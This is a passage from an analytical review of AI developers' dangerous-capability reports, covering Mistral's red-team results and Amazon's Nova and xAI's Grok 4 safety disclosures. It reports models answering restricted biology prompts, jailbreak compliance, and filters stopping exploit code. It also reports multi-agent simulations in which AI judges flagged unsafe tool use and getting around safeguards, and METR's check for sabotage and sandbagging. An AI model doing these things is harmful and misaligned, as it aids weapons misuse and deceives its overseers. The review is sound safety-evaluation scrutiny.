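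This paper also warrants some caution. Its reference list wrongly names a Sam Altman as a co-author of the WMDP benchmark. *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, Enkrypt AI's web version of the study, gives model rates from 18.9% to 84.3%, while the paper gives 2% to 96%. Different ways of averaging might explain part of the discrepancy, but Enkrypt AI should have reconciled the two.

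The table shows the ratios from these studies alongside the underlying rates. The figures for rival models in the first two rows are calculated from Enkrypt AI's ratios.

| Comparison | Mistral model | Rival | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI, CBRN, "40 times" | 90% | 2.25% | 40 | 88 |
| Enkrypt AI, CBRN, "18 times" | 90% | 5% | 18 | 85 |
| Kumar and colleagues, lowest rates (Claude Opus 4) | 89% | 2% | 44 | 87 |
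| Kumar and colleagues, highest rates (Claude Opus 4) | 96% | 28% | 3.4 | 68 |
| *AgentHarm*, harm score, no attack (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82.2% | 13.5% | 6.1 | 69 |
| Ford and colleagues, Pixtral Large (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 36 |
| Ford and colleagues, Pixtral Large (GPT-5) | 55% | 27% | 2.0 | 28 |

The ratio ranges from 2 to 44, mostly because the rival's rate ranges from 2% to 28%. The rates for Mistral's models are all between 55% and 96%.

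Test results for a model as old as Mistral 7B depend heavily on what testers ask and how they count the responses. *TriEval* (2026), a small comparison of four models, found that Mistral 7B declined every abusive request, including one for a message telling somebody that they are worthless. The prompts were blunt, and the other three models also declined them all. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), Mistral 7B gave a harmful response in all 23 cases where it had accepted a harmful request and called a tool, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 86%.

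### Whether newer models did better

Enkrypt AI gave both Pixtral models the same prompts in May 2025, but its text doesn't report separate rates for them. Appen also gave both models the same prompts, and reported rates of 62% for Pixtral 12B in the first round and 55% for Pixtral Large in the second. Some of this modest improvement may come from the change in reviewers, from 17 to 12. The rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rose by 8 and 10 points over the same period, but from a much lower start. The later Enkrypt AI study shows no sign of progress by mid-2025. It can't show a trend either, because it tested "mistral-small-latest", a label for whichever version Mistral is serving at the time, and doesn't specify the version.

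The 2026 tests by journalists and public bodies mostly concern propaganda. *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time when prompted* describes an audit of Mistral's chat assistant by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Mistral didn't respond to two emails from NewsGuard that April or to messages sent to two of Mistral's communications heads. The French armed forces ministry had agreed in January to make Mistral's models available to all its branches. In June, Estonia's language institute put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models to test whether they would recognise and counter disinformation. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Mistral's models were among the weaker ones, behind Claude, some versions of Grok and some Chinese models. These results are weak evidence about weapons risks, because a model that repeats propaganda may still refuse to discuss nerve agents.

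The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel grades nine developers, gave Mistral an F for current harms and the lowest overall score, 0.33. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66. The index judges each company across many indicators, so it can't show whether a given model refuses more requests than the one before.

Mistral's strongest model is too recent for any of these tests. *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, dated 6 October 2026, describes a model with a trillion parameters. Mistral AI considers it the best open model for cybersecurity work, among other things, and promises to release the weights by the end of that month. Pixtral-12b, the smaller of the two models Enkrypt AI tested, had about 12 billion parameters.

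## July 2025 onward: Amazon's tests of its Nova models

Amazon has published much more about the risks of its models than Mistral has. It issued a safety framework in February 2025 and has since released two dangerous capability reports on its Nova models, in July 2025 and January 2026. Each report concludes that the model it covers is safe to release, and each came out about two months after that model went on sale. Neither specifies a score that would have led Amazon to a different conclusion.

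### Three thresholds

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets one capability threshold for each of three dangers: CBRN weapons, hacking and automated AI research. A model reaches the CBRN threshold if it can provide "expert-level, interactive instruction" that goes materially beyond other public research and tools, and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". It reaches the hacking threshold if it would let a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It reaches the AI research threshold if it could fully replace human researchers and, by itself, create and release frontier models that pose a severe risk.

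Amazon's thresholds are high enough that a model can be dangerous without reaching any of them. A model that helped a novice do most of the work of building a weapon, or made a trained biologist much faster, would not reach the first threshold. One that did nine-tenths of an AI laboratory's work would not reach the third.

Amazon plans to test its models in two stages. "Maximal capability evaluations" are meant to find the limits of what a model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections are good enough. If a model reaches a threshold, the testing team tells the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then have to approve a plan for two kinds of protection. Safety measures, such as refusal training and filters, stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability. Security measures stop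 anyone from stealing the weights or disabling the filters. Amazon tests the model again with these protections in place, and if they don't adequately contain the risk, it delays the release until it has found better ones.

Amazon also promised to publish information about its safety evaluation "in connection with the launch" of a frontier model and to revisit the framework at least once a year. It did not promise to publish scores or to publish anything on launch day.

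### Nova Premier on biology and chemistry

Amazon made Nova Premier, then its most capable model, generally available on 30 April 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) followed 68 days later, on 7 July. It is described in its own text as the first "system-card-style disclosure" of how the model performed against the thresholds. Its reference list shows that the Amazon team consulted two rival companies' documents on 23 June, so they were apparently still writing nearly eight weeks after launch. The framework requires tests before release, and Amazon may well have run them then, but the report doesn't date any of them.

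Amazon ran four automated biology and chemistry tests on Nova Premier and compared the results with those of the earlier Nova Pro. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Nova Premier gained two points in biology and three in chemistry. It improved much more on laboratory procedure, rising from 34% to 48% on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions about repairing faulty protocols, and from 10% to 23% on BioLP-bench.

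Krishna and colleagues give no human scores for these tests, although such scores exist and would have helped Amazon's case. Nova Premier scored well below expert level on both laboratory tests, which is some evidence that it couldn't guide a novice through the practical work a weapon requires. Instead, the team notes that the model's WMDP scores are between 40% and 90%, the range it considers typical of frontier models. Random guessing scores 25%, so nearly any competent model would be within that range.

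The July report has no result for VCT, the virology test, though its makers had published it that April. Nova Premier's score, 30%, appeared six months later in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next model. Expert virologists average 22.1%, and Nova Pro had scored 15%. Amazon may have run the test only after July, but Nova Premier's least reassuring benchmark result became public almost nine months after the model went on sale, and Amazon did not point out that it was above the expert average.

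The table combines the scores from both reports. The comparison figures come from elsewhere, except the one for VCT.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% | 25%, guessing |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% | 25%, guessing |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% | 79%, experts |
| BioLP-bench | 10–11% | 23% | 24% | 38.4%, experts |
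| VCT | 15% | 30% | 29% | 22.1%, expert virologists |
| CyBench, unguided | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | no standard figure |
| CyBench, guided | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% | no standard figure |

Amazon also brought in Nemesys Insights, the firm that had tested the first Nova models on radiological and nuclear threats. Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways to deliver an agent. It excluded questions that appear word for word in WMDP. Three specialists blindly scored each of Nova Premier's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety.

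The model refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. Those answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where a lower risk score is safer. The model directly answered 44 prompts that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond", apparently without anyone trying to trick it. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate at 61%, which implies that about 72 prompts carried that mark.

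Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons, and stressed that its analysis was limited and exploratory. The model seems to have stayed below the threshold mainly because its answers were incomplete. But the threshold concerns interactive instruction, and Nemesys seems to have scored a single answer to each prompt. A user who gets an accurate but incomplete answer can ask about the missing part, and the test doesn't show how complete the answers would have become after a few more questions.

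The report's abstract lists uplift studies among the methods, but the Nemesys exercise was not an uplift study, even by the definition in Amazon's framework. No participant attempted a task with the model's help, and there was no control group. It also covered only biology. The only evidence on chemical weapons is one multiple-choice test, and there is almost no evidence on radiological or nuclear weapons.

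### Hacking tests with the filters on

Krishna and colleagues used two kinds of automated hacking test: questions about computer security, and the 40 capture-the-flag challenges of CyBench. Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on the questions and no better on the challenges. The July report gives these results only as bar charts. The later report puts both models at 2.5% on CyBench without guidance, which is one challenge out of 40, and at 7.5% with guidance, which is three. (The scale on the July chart runs to 20%, an odd choice for such short bars, so Amazon may have scored the challenges differently at the time.)

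Nova Premier took at least some of these practice challenges with its safeguards on, so its score of one in 40 may understate what the model can do. Otherwise, a score that low would presumably mean the model is a long way from helping people find and exploit new vulnerabilities in real software. According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), one filter checks each request before the model receives it, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. In one CyBench challenge, Nova Premier had worked out how to attack a program through the way it loads stored data, but a filter cut it off before it wrote the attack code.

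The team offers a similar explanation for several other failures. In the code-breaking puzzles, the model often described the right approach but left out the last steps, which the team thinks likely reflects its safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If so, these challenges measured the safeguards, and nobody knows how well Nova Premier can hack without them. If the model was instead unable to finish, the team's explanation is wrong and the low score is good evidence of low ability. Inability seems more likely, because Nova Premier also failed to finish harmless engineering tasks in the AI research tests. Amazon could have settled the question by rerunning the challenges with the filters off, as a "maximal capability" evaluation would seem to require.

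Amazon's own security staff then ran two exercises. They guided the model step by step towards writing malware that security software wouldn't detect, and they gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it would find flaws that had since been fixed. They concluded that the model met the requirements because it deflected the requests or the filters intervened when the conversation turned to advanced ways of evading detection. That conclusion is about safeguards, and the report doesn't give the number of flaws the model found in the old programs, which would have been more direct evidence on a threshold about discovering vulnerabilities. The report also doesn't name an outside reviewer for any of the hacking work.

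### Automated AI research

The tests of AI research used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems that the model works on alone with limited computing power. In one, Nova Premier had to repair a language model with deliberately corrupted embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside the model. It worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, but its submission crashed when the scoring program ran it. In another, it had to make a training program run faster without changing the result. It made some sensible edits, though Amazon gives no score. In the third, it had to rebuild a model using only a short list of permitted operations. The rebuilt model worked, with prediction errors about as large as the starting model's.

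METR reviewed full transcripts of six tasks. It rescored the submissions by hand and found that each one either didn't work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. It saw no sign that refusals were hiding the model's ability, and it judged that better prompting or modest extra training would probably not change the conclusion. METR had some prior involvement in the project because it had given Amazon feedback on the framework. This is still the best-supported conclusion in the report, because an outside group checked the work and considered whether the model could have done better. The tasks the model failed were far easier than running an AI laboratory.

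METR also read logs from simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed on a research goal. It looked for sabotage, deception and attempts to game the scoring, and found none. However, it noted that the filters had been running, and recommended repeating some of the tests without them in case the model was sandbagging (performing below its real ability). The July report doesn't mention repeating these tests.

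Amazon ran 100 rounds of the simulations for each model and had other AI models judge the copies for behaviour such as using tools unsafely or getting around safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's copies, compared with 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. At least one flag came up in 56% of Nova Premier's scenarios and 33% of Nova Pro's. Amazon attributes the increase to Nova Premier's more complex behaviour and reports that none of it crossed a threshold. However, this behaviour was very unlikely to cross one, because none of the three thresholds concerns a model that breaks rules of its own accord.

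### From the results to "safe for public release"

Krishna and colleagues write that "external reviewers concur that the model remains safe for public release". This claim is broader than either reviewer's conclusion as the report describes it. Nemesys assessed biological threats and found that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold. METR found that the model was below the threshold for automated AI research.

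Amazon doesn't say what score on any test would have put Nova Premier over a threshold, or even led to more testing. Readers therefore can't tell whether an average accuracy of 8.7 out of 10 is close to Amazon's limit or far below it. If the next model scored 9.5, nobody outside the company would have grounds to object that Amazon had raised the limit.

The report also doesn't compare the model with what is already public, although the CBRN and hacking thresholds depend on that comparison. Nearly all of its comparisons are with Nova Pro, Amazon's earlier model. By mid-2025, Amazon could perhaps have argued that Nova Premier added little to what people could already get from stronger models, but it would have needed results to show that.

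Amazon reasonably kept the 120 biology prompts and the model's answers private, but it could safely have published a fuller summary of them, including how much the three experts agreed and how many prompts each considered unacceptable. It could also have quoted Nemesys's conclusions.

The verdict is probably right for hacking and AI research, where the model failed at much easier tasks than the thresholds describe. The case for it is weaker in biology. Nova Premier was poor at fixing laboratory protocols, but it scored above expert virologists on VCT and accurately answered most of the questions it should have refused. Amazon judged that the model still couldn't reliably instruct a novice, which may be correct, but nobody had tested it with novices.

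### Nova 2 Lite and the study of 800 people

Amazon launched its next generation of models on 2 December 2025 and published the Nova 2 Lite report on 27 January 2026, eight weeks later. The delay was slightly shorter than for Nova Premier, but customers had started using the model well before the report came out.

Krishna and colleagues made several improvements, including adding VCT, printing the CyBench scores, and testing the model at three levels of reasoning effort. For the biology and chemistry tests, they reported the best result, which is good practice because an average would have understated what a determined user can get. They also added a test using chemical images of 105 substances, in which the model had to recognise a chemical from its structure, judge whether it was dangerous, and either answer the question or refuse. Nova 2 Lite was less accurate than Nova Premier on this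 test but refused dangerous questions more reliably. Amazon's text gives no figures for either finding.

Nova 2 Lite, which Amazon sells as a faster and cheaper model, scored about the same as Nova Premier on every biology test and five points higher on WMDP's chemistry questions.

The biggest change was Nemesys's study of nearly 800 participants, about five times as many as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Nemesys concluded that Nova 2 Lite was below the overall CBRN threshold, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on the relevant topics.

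Amazon deserves credit for publishing that finding and for acting on it when the framework didn't oblige it to. The finding also shows why the gap in the July report mattered. Nova Premier had gone on sale with almost no published evidence on radiological weapons, the only area where the first large study found a problem. Amazon doesn't say whether Nova Premier gives similar help, or whether it added the new filters to that model.

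Amazon describes the study in one paragraph. It doesn't report who the participants were, what tasks they attempted, how long they had, or how large the radiological uplift was. It calls the exercise both an uplift study and red-teaming, and doesn't mention a control group, although uplift is hard to measure without one. If there was a control group, it would matter whether its members could use other companies' language models, because such access would make Nova's contribution look smaller.

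The number of participants doesn't make up for these omissions. If Nemesys split 800 people into two equal groups and about half of them succeeded at the task, the study would usually detect a difference of about ten percentage points. If it also split them equally among the four kinds of weapon, each comparison would have about 100 people per group, and the study would usually detect only differences of about 20 points or more. It could easily have missed a smaller but still worrying effect in biology.

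The safeguards also seem to have been on. Amazon writes that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which makes sense only if those systems were running. If so, the study measured how much the model helps people with its safeguards on. That is relevant to ordinary customers, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. Amazon also reports no test of the strengthened radiological filters and doesn't say whether it added them before or after the launch.

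### Better at hacking, with the same doubts

Nova 2 Lite solved four of the 40 CyBench challenges (10%) without guidance and six (15%) with it, while Nova Premier had solved one and three. Amazon calls this a 7.5% improvement, but the difference is 7.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came on the easiest challenges, and with only 40 challenges, some of it may be luck.

Amazon again presents the model's failures as a sign of good character. In one challenge, Nova 2 Lite had to work out how a compression program stored its data, and it gave the size of one field as four bytes instead of eight. Krishna and colleagues write that this "avoided completing the final flag extraction step", but it was a mistake that a later model may not make. They also suggest that Nova's abilities "naturally align" with education and defence, but the evidence is mostly that it solved easy challenges and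 failed hard ones.

Amazon's staff tested the model more realistically than before. They used Hack The Box, which provides practice networks to break into, including private challenges whose solutions the model couldn't have seen. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They found only a marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline", and concluded that the model was below the threshold. The quoted phrase probably means that people did less than 10% better with the model than without it. It could also mean that the model came within 10% of human performance, which would be much more worrying.

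The threshold is also defined inconsistently. Under the framework, a model reaches it by enabling a "moderately skilled actor" to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. The Nova 2 Lite report at one point replaces this with a "non-expert", which makes the threshold harder to reach because a non-expert needs more help, but later refers to moderately skilled actors again. This is probably careless drafting. A model that solves 10% of CyBench would most likely fall below either version, but the difference could determine whether a stronger model crosses the threshold.

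Amazon printed METR's statement on automated AI research verbatim, which is more informative than the paraphrase in July and close to what McCaslin and colleagues recommend when a developer can't publish everything. METR says it relied mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon, and it doesn't claim to have tested the model itself. Amazon also gave it information to rule out "severe under-elicitation" (testing that draws out far less than the model can do) and to establish the longest Amazon could have used the model internally before release. METR concluded that Nova 2 Lite was below the threshold. The transcripts support this. In one task, the model tried out designs for a language model but overlooked the need to train one.

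The introduction lists "multi-agent stress tests" among the methods, as the July report did, but this time there are no results from them. Flags had nearly doubled from Nova Pro to Nova Premier, so it would have been useful to know whether they kept rising.

### The rest of the Nova 2 family

Nova 2 Lite was the smaller of two reasoning models in the new family. Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 also covers the more capable reasoning model, Nova 2 Pro, along with Omni, which can produce images, and Sonic, which works with speech. Amazon promised to publish safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". It doesn't appear to have published one for Nova 2 Pro.

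Amazon may not have broken its promise, which doesn't cover previews. Nova 2 Pro started as a preview, open to some customers before its general release. But preview customers can still misuse a model, and a company that tests its smaller model first can keep a stronger one in preview, and in use, for months without publishing test results for it.

Amazon also applies the Nova 2 Lite results to Nova Act, a service whose agents operate websites and other software for users. Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, and Amazon calls the results "indicative" for that version. That may well be true if the changes to the model were small, but Amazon doesn't describe them. Training a model to act by itself on the web could plausibly affect its hacking ability more than its knowledge of virology.

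Amazon's other public documents mostly cite the same evidence. At the end of October 2025, Amazon answered a questionnaire from the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 reporting programme hosted by the OECD. When asked whether it publishes the results of its risk evaluations, it cited the Nova Premier report and its service cards, which describe what each model is for, its limitations and how customers should use it. The cards help companies decide whether to build a product on Nova, but they do not replace a dangerous capability report.

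The framework was due for its first annual review in February 2026. The Nova 2 Lite report, published a few days earlier, still relied on the 2025 version, and there is no clear sign of a revised one since. Amazon promised only to revisit the text each year and update it "as necessary", so it could have reviewed the framework without changing anything. By then it had reason to make at least one change, because it had found meaningful uplift in radiological attack planning and the framework has no level between an ordinary model and one that has reached the threshold.

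### Ergo and the loss of the filters

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a 598-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Amazon (2026) introduced it as a model for software engineering and long autonomous tasks. The announcement compares it with other models on twelve benchmarks of coding, science, machine learning and office work, none of which tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. It is unclear whether Amazon has published such results elsewhere, such as in the model's technical documentation.

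The Nova reports can't fill that gap, because Ergo appears to be a much stronger programmer than the models they covered. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 55.3 but behind the newest closed models. Nova 2 Lite solved four of 40 hacking challenges. Its results support no conclusion about Ergo's ability to find vulnerabilities, because a good programmer has many of the skills a hacker needs.

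Much of Amazon's safety argument for Nova also doesn't apply to a model with open weights. Amazon judged Nova Premier safe "under the current mitigation stack", which meant refusal training, filters and continuous monitoring. Someone who runs Ergo on their own computer can leave out the filters, and Amazon can't monitor what they ask. When Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, Amazon was able to change the filters for every customer, but it can't do that for copies of Ergo already downloaded.

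Amazon's framework lists some protections that stay with a downloaded model: removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and training it to resist customers' attempts to undo that teaching. The last protection is the most important for an open-weight model. Outsiders can now test it on Ergo by retraining the model and measuring how quickly the refusals disappear.

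## July and August 2025: Grok 4 is released and its safety report follows

xAI published its first dangerous capability report on 20 August 2025, six weeks after it released the model the report covers, Grok 4. Amazon had taken almost ten weeks over Nova Premier. But Amazon could point to low scores on many of its tests, and xAI could not. Grok 4 scored far above expert virologists on VCT, and xAI's case for calling the risk low depended on safeguards, some of which it seems to have added after the release.

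### A release without a model card

In its announcement of 9 July, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI called the model "the most intelligent model in the world". It was available that day to subscribers and, through xAI's API, to software developers. The announcement gives scores for science, mathematics, programming and running a simulated vending-machine business, but none for weapons or hacking. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that week that Grok 4 had no model card.

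When xAI called Grok 4 the best model in the world, it gave up the excuse that the Seoul commitments didn't apply to its model. Companies that trail the leaders can make that excuse.

By 17 July two safety researchers had complained publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and pointed out that it had published nothing about dangerous capability tests. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk*, he added that even DeepSeek's R1, which is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needs a jailbreak. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and, according to Nolan, wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could check that xAI had published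 no card.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous capability tests, but he gave no results and left Marks's questions open. He was in a good position to know about the tests, since he had co-written four of those that xAI later reported (WMDP, VCT, AgentHarm and MASK, a test of lying). xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed. Hendrycks's reply made xAI's silence harder to excuse, because if the company had results by mid-July, it held them back for about five weeks.

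Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, published a short card 22 days later, and added details of its risk tests on 28 April (Mowshowitz, 2025, *AI #131 Part 2*). Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which Google denied. OpenAI had also released models before publishing their cards, and it released GPT-4.1 that April without one. Unlike xAI, both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on their major releases.

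xAI took only about a week longer to publish its card than Google had taken to publish its full results. Unlike in Google's case, though, nobody outside the company knew in July whether a card would ever appear.

### What users and officials couldn't know

Five days after the release, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with several AI companies (CDAO, 2025). xAI's contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also received awards. The same day, xAI said it had joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a list of approved suppliers to the federal government (Mathews, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, 2025). Any federal department or office could now buy its products.

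The Defense Department may have seen test results in private, but an agency that bought Grok through the schedule or a company building on the API had no published results to read. They couldn't find out how much the model knew about making weapons, whether xAI had tested it with safeguards off, or which filters were running.

Members of the public had meanwhile found that Grok 4 would answer requests about chemical weapons without a jailbreak, as one tester described in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. This was public evidence of weak safeguards, but any evidence xAI already had that the model was strong in biology stayed inside the company. An official deciding whether to worry needed both kinds of evidence, because the public information in July left open the possibility that Grok 4 knew too little for its weak refusals to matter.

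OpenAI handled a similar problem differently that month. It released an agent with extra biology precautions, including a stricter check on every prompt about the subject, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Customers at least knew that OpenAI considered the risk serious and what it was doing about it.

The August card didn't fill this gap. xAI reports results for the versions "now available to our customers", which by then had a system prompt with additional instructions against harmful requests. The card gives no refusal rate for the model as released, so xAI has published no figure for how often Grok 4 refused dangerous requests in its first weeks. It also gives no dates for the tests, so it doesn't show whether the capability tests came before the launch.

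### What Grok 4 could do

xAI tested two versions of the model, the one it sells through the API and the one in its web app. It removed the safeguards for the capability tests.

| Test | API version | Web version | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1%, expert virologists |
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4%, experts |
| WMDP, biology | 87% | 88% | 25%, guessing |
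| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 85% | 25%, guessing |
| WMDP, cyber | 79% | not reported | 25%, guessing |
| CyBench, unguided | 43% | not reported | 2.5%, Nova Premier |

The web version's VCT score is more than three times the expert average. It is also 11 points above the API version's score, which xAI doesn't explain; the web version may have been able to search the internet. xAI left out the questions with images, but those would have to be far harder than the rest to account for the whole gap with the experts. On CyBench, Grok 4's score of 43% means it solved about 17 of the 40 challenges. Amazon's Nova Premier, released ten weeks earlier, solved one.

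All the biology and chemistry tests consist of written questions. They measure the model's knowledge and its ability to spot errors in a protocol, but not how far a novice would get with its help. xAI reports no uplift study and no attempt by specialists to get a usable plan out of the model. It also reports nothing on whether Grok 4 could automate AI research, which is one of Amazon's three thresholds.

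xAI didn't test radiological or nuclear abilities either. It argues that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to have trained on it, and that they closely monitor nuclear materials. This argument is reasonable for nuclear bombs but weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and don't need a secret design. Five months later, Amazon reported that a study of its Nova 2 Lite had found meaningful uplift in this area, although Nova 2 Lite scored far lower than Grok 4 on VCT.

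xAI's two documents of 20 August are also hard to reconcile on this point. In the card it writes that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, while in its new safety framework it bases its view of the risk on "assessments to date". Perhaps it meant that staff had thought the matter through without testing the model.

### Why xAI called the risk low

xAI didn't play down the biology results. It named biology as the area of highest concern and cited research arguing that frontier models make biological weapons much easier to create. It then argued that a high score shows a greater ability to help with weapons, "not necessarily increased risk", because refusals and filters prevent users from getting that help. With those safeguards in place, it judged the overall risk of misuse to be low.

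This argument is more candid than Amazon's. Amazon had to argue that Nova Premier fell below a threshold it never expressed as a score, while xAI assumed that its model was dangerous without safeguards. xAI's reasoning is also valid for a model that people can use only through its servers. But the argument then depends on how well the safeguards work, and the card provides much less information about that.

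The main evidence is the compliance rate on harmful requests, which was 0.00 for both versions and at most 0.01 with jailbreaks. xAI chose requests that demonstrate "clear intent" to commit a crime, and it claims only that the model refuses requests of that kind. Someone planning an attack has good reason to hide that intent and ask as a student or vaccine researcher would, and the test doesn't cover such requests.

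The average also mixes weapons with fraud, violence and other crimes, and xAI gives no separate figure for weapons. A rate that rounds to 0.00 could still include two dozen answers in a set of 5,000 questions. If only a hundred of those questions were about biological weapons, the model could have answered nearly a quarter of them. That is unlikely, but a breakdown by subject would have ruled it out.

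xAI says it runs narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products. They are the most important safeguard against a careful attacker because they look for topics as well as intent, and so are supposed to catch disguised requests. xAI publishes no results for them, such as how many dangerous requests they catch, how many harmless ones they block, or whether anyone tried to get past them.

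Grok 4 did worse when it had tools. On *AgentHarm*, it complied with 14% of malicious requests without any attack, about the same share as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original study. xAI describes the benchmark as measuring models with and without jailbreaks but reports only the result without them. The other result would have been useful because Claude did far worse under attack.

For ordinary refusals, xAI relied heavily on the system prompt, the text that instructs the model before each conversation. xAI reported that including the refusal policy there greatly reduced harmful answers because the model reasons over the policy before it replies. A company can change a system prompt in minutes, so the refusal rates in the card are valid only as long as xAI keeps the instructions it tested. Days before the release of Grok 4, an earlier version had praised Hitler on X, and a post from Grok's account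 later attributed this to a set of prompts, as Willison noted.

xAI made a different argument about hacking. It had no special filters for it and relied on its basic refusal policy, arguing that Grok 4 was still worse than a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish. It attributed this finding to third-party testing but did not name the testers or the test.

### A paragraph that disappeared

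Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, reports that the first version of the card named the testers as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that xAI removed every mention of the institute on 21 or 22 August. xAI didn't announce the change or update the date on the card.

Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, reproduced the missing paragraph. The institute had tested Grok 4 on chemical weapons, biological weapons and hacking. According to xAI's summary, the institute found that without safeguards the model "poses a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon, a risk similar to that of other frontier models on the market. It also found that Grok 4 was about as capable at hacking as its competitors and fell short of human professionals in a realistic exercise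 that required chaining several exploits with little guidance.

This was the most useful paragraph in the card because it contained the only outside evidence on biological weapons and the only statement about what the model might do for someone without training. It also helped xAI in one respect, since a risk similar to that of other available models is easier to defend than a new one. Stein-Perlman found it somewhat suspicious that xAI removed the evaluator's name but kept the conclusion about hacking. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the institute objecting to how xAI had described its work, but xAI hasn't given one. Readers of the current card have to trust the hacking result without being told who produced it.

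### Two limits in the August framework

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared on the same day as the card, three months after the deadline xAI had set itself. The draft had given example thresholds for six benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill. xAI now dropped those figures and set two limits that a model must meet before deployment. It still listed most of the six benchmarks, but without even an example threshold, so no result on VCT or CyBench would by itself require it to act.

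The first limit concerns biological and chemical weapons. xAI built a set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. The questions relate to the part of the framework that is worked out in most detail, a list of five "critical steps" at which xAI wants to stop an attacker:

- planning an attack
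- getting around controls on restricted supplies and equipment
- acquiring or producing listed pathogens and chemicals
- understanding how to alter traits such as transmissibility
- laboratory methods for growing, modifying and testing pathogens that infect animals

SecureBio, RAND and two other organisations helped to identify them. The filters look for these topics in particular.

A limit on answers suits xAI's argument, because the risk from a closed model depends on what users can get from it. But the limit of 1 in 20 is an average. If xAI spread the restricted questions evenly over the five steps, a model could pass while answering almost a quarter of those on laboratory methods, as long as it refused all the rest. xAI also doesn't specify whether the limit applies under jailbreaks. As Stein-Perlman points out, that matters a great deal, since someone who finds one jailbreak that works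 every time can get answers however low the average is.

The card doesn't report Grok 4's result on this test. The near-zero rates come from the other set of questions, which covers crimes of all kinds. xAI published a limit for biological weapons on the same day as the card for Grok 4, its most capable model, but readers still can't tell whether the model met the limit.

The second limit is meant to address loss of control. It requires a model's "dishonesty rate" on MASK to be below 0.5. Grok 4's rate was 0.43, so it passed.

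xAI left itself some room around both limits. Vetted customers may get answers that other users don't. xAI also kept the draft's exceptions for information that is easy to find and for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the risks. Mowshowitz objected that the section on deployment decisions contains no procedure and no point at which anyone could veto a release. xAI's next framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) of 30 December, kept both limits unchanged.

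### How MASK measures lying

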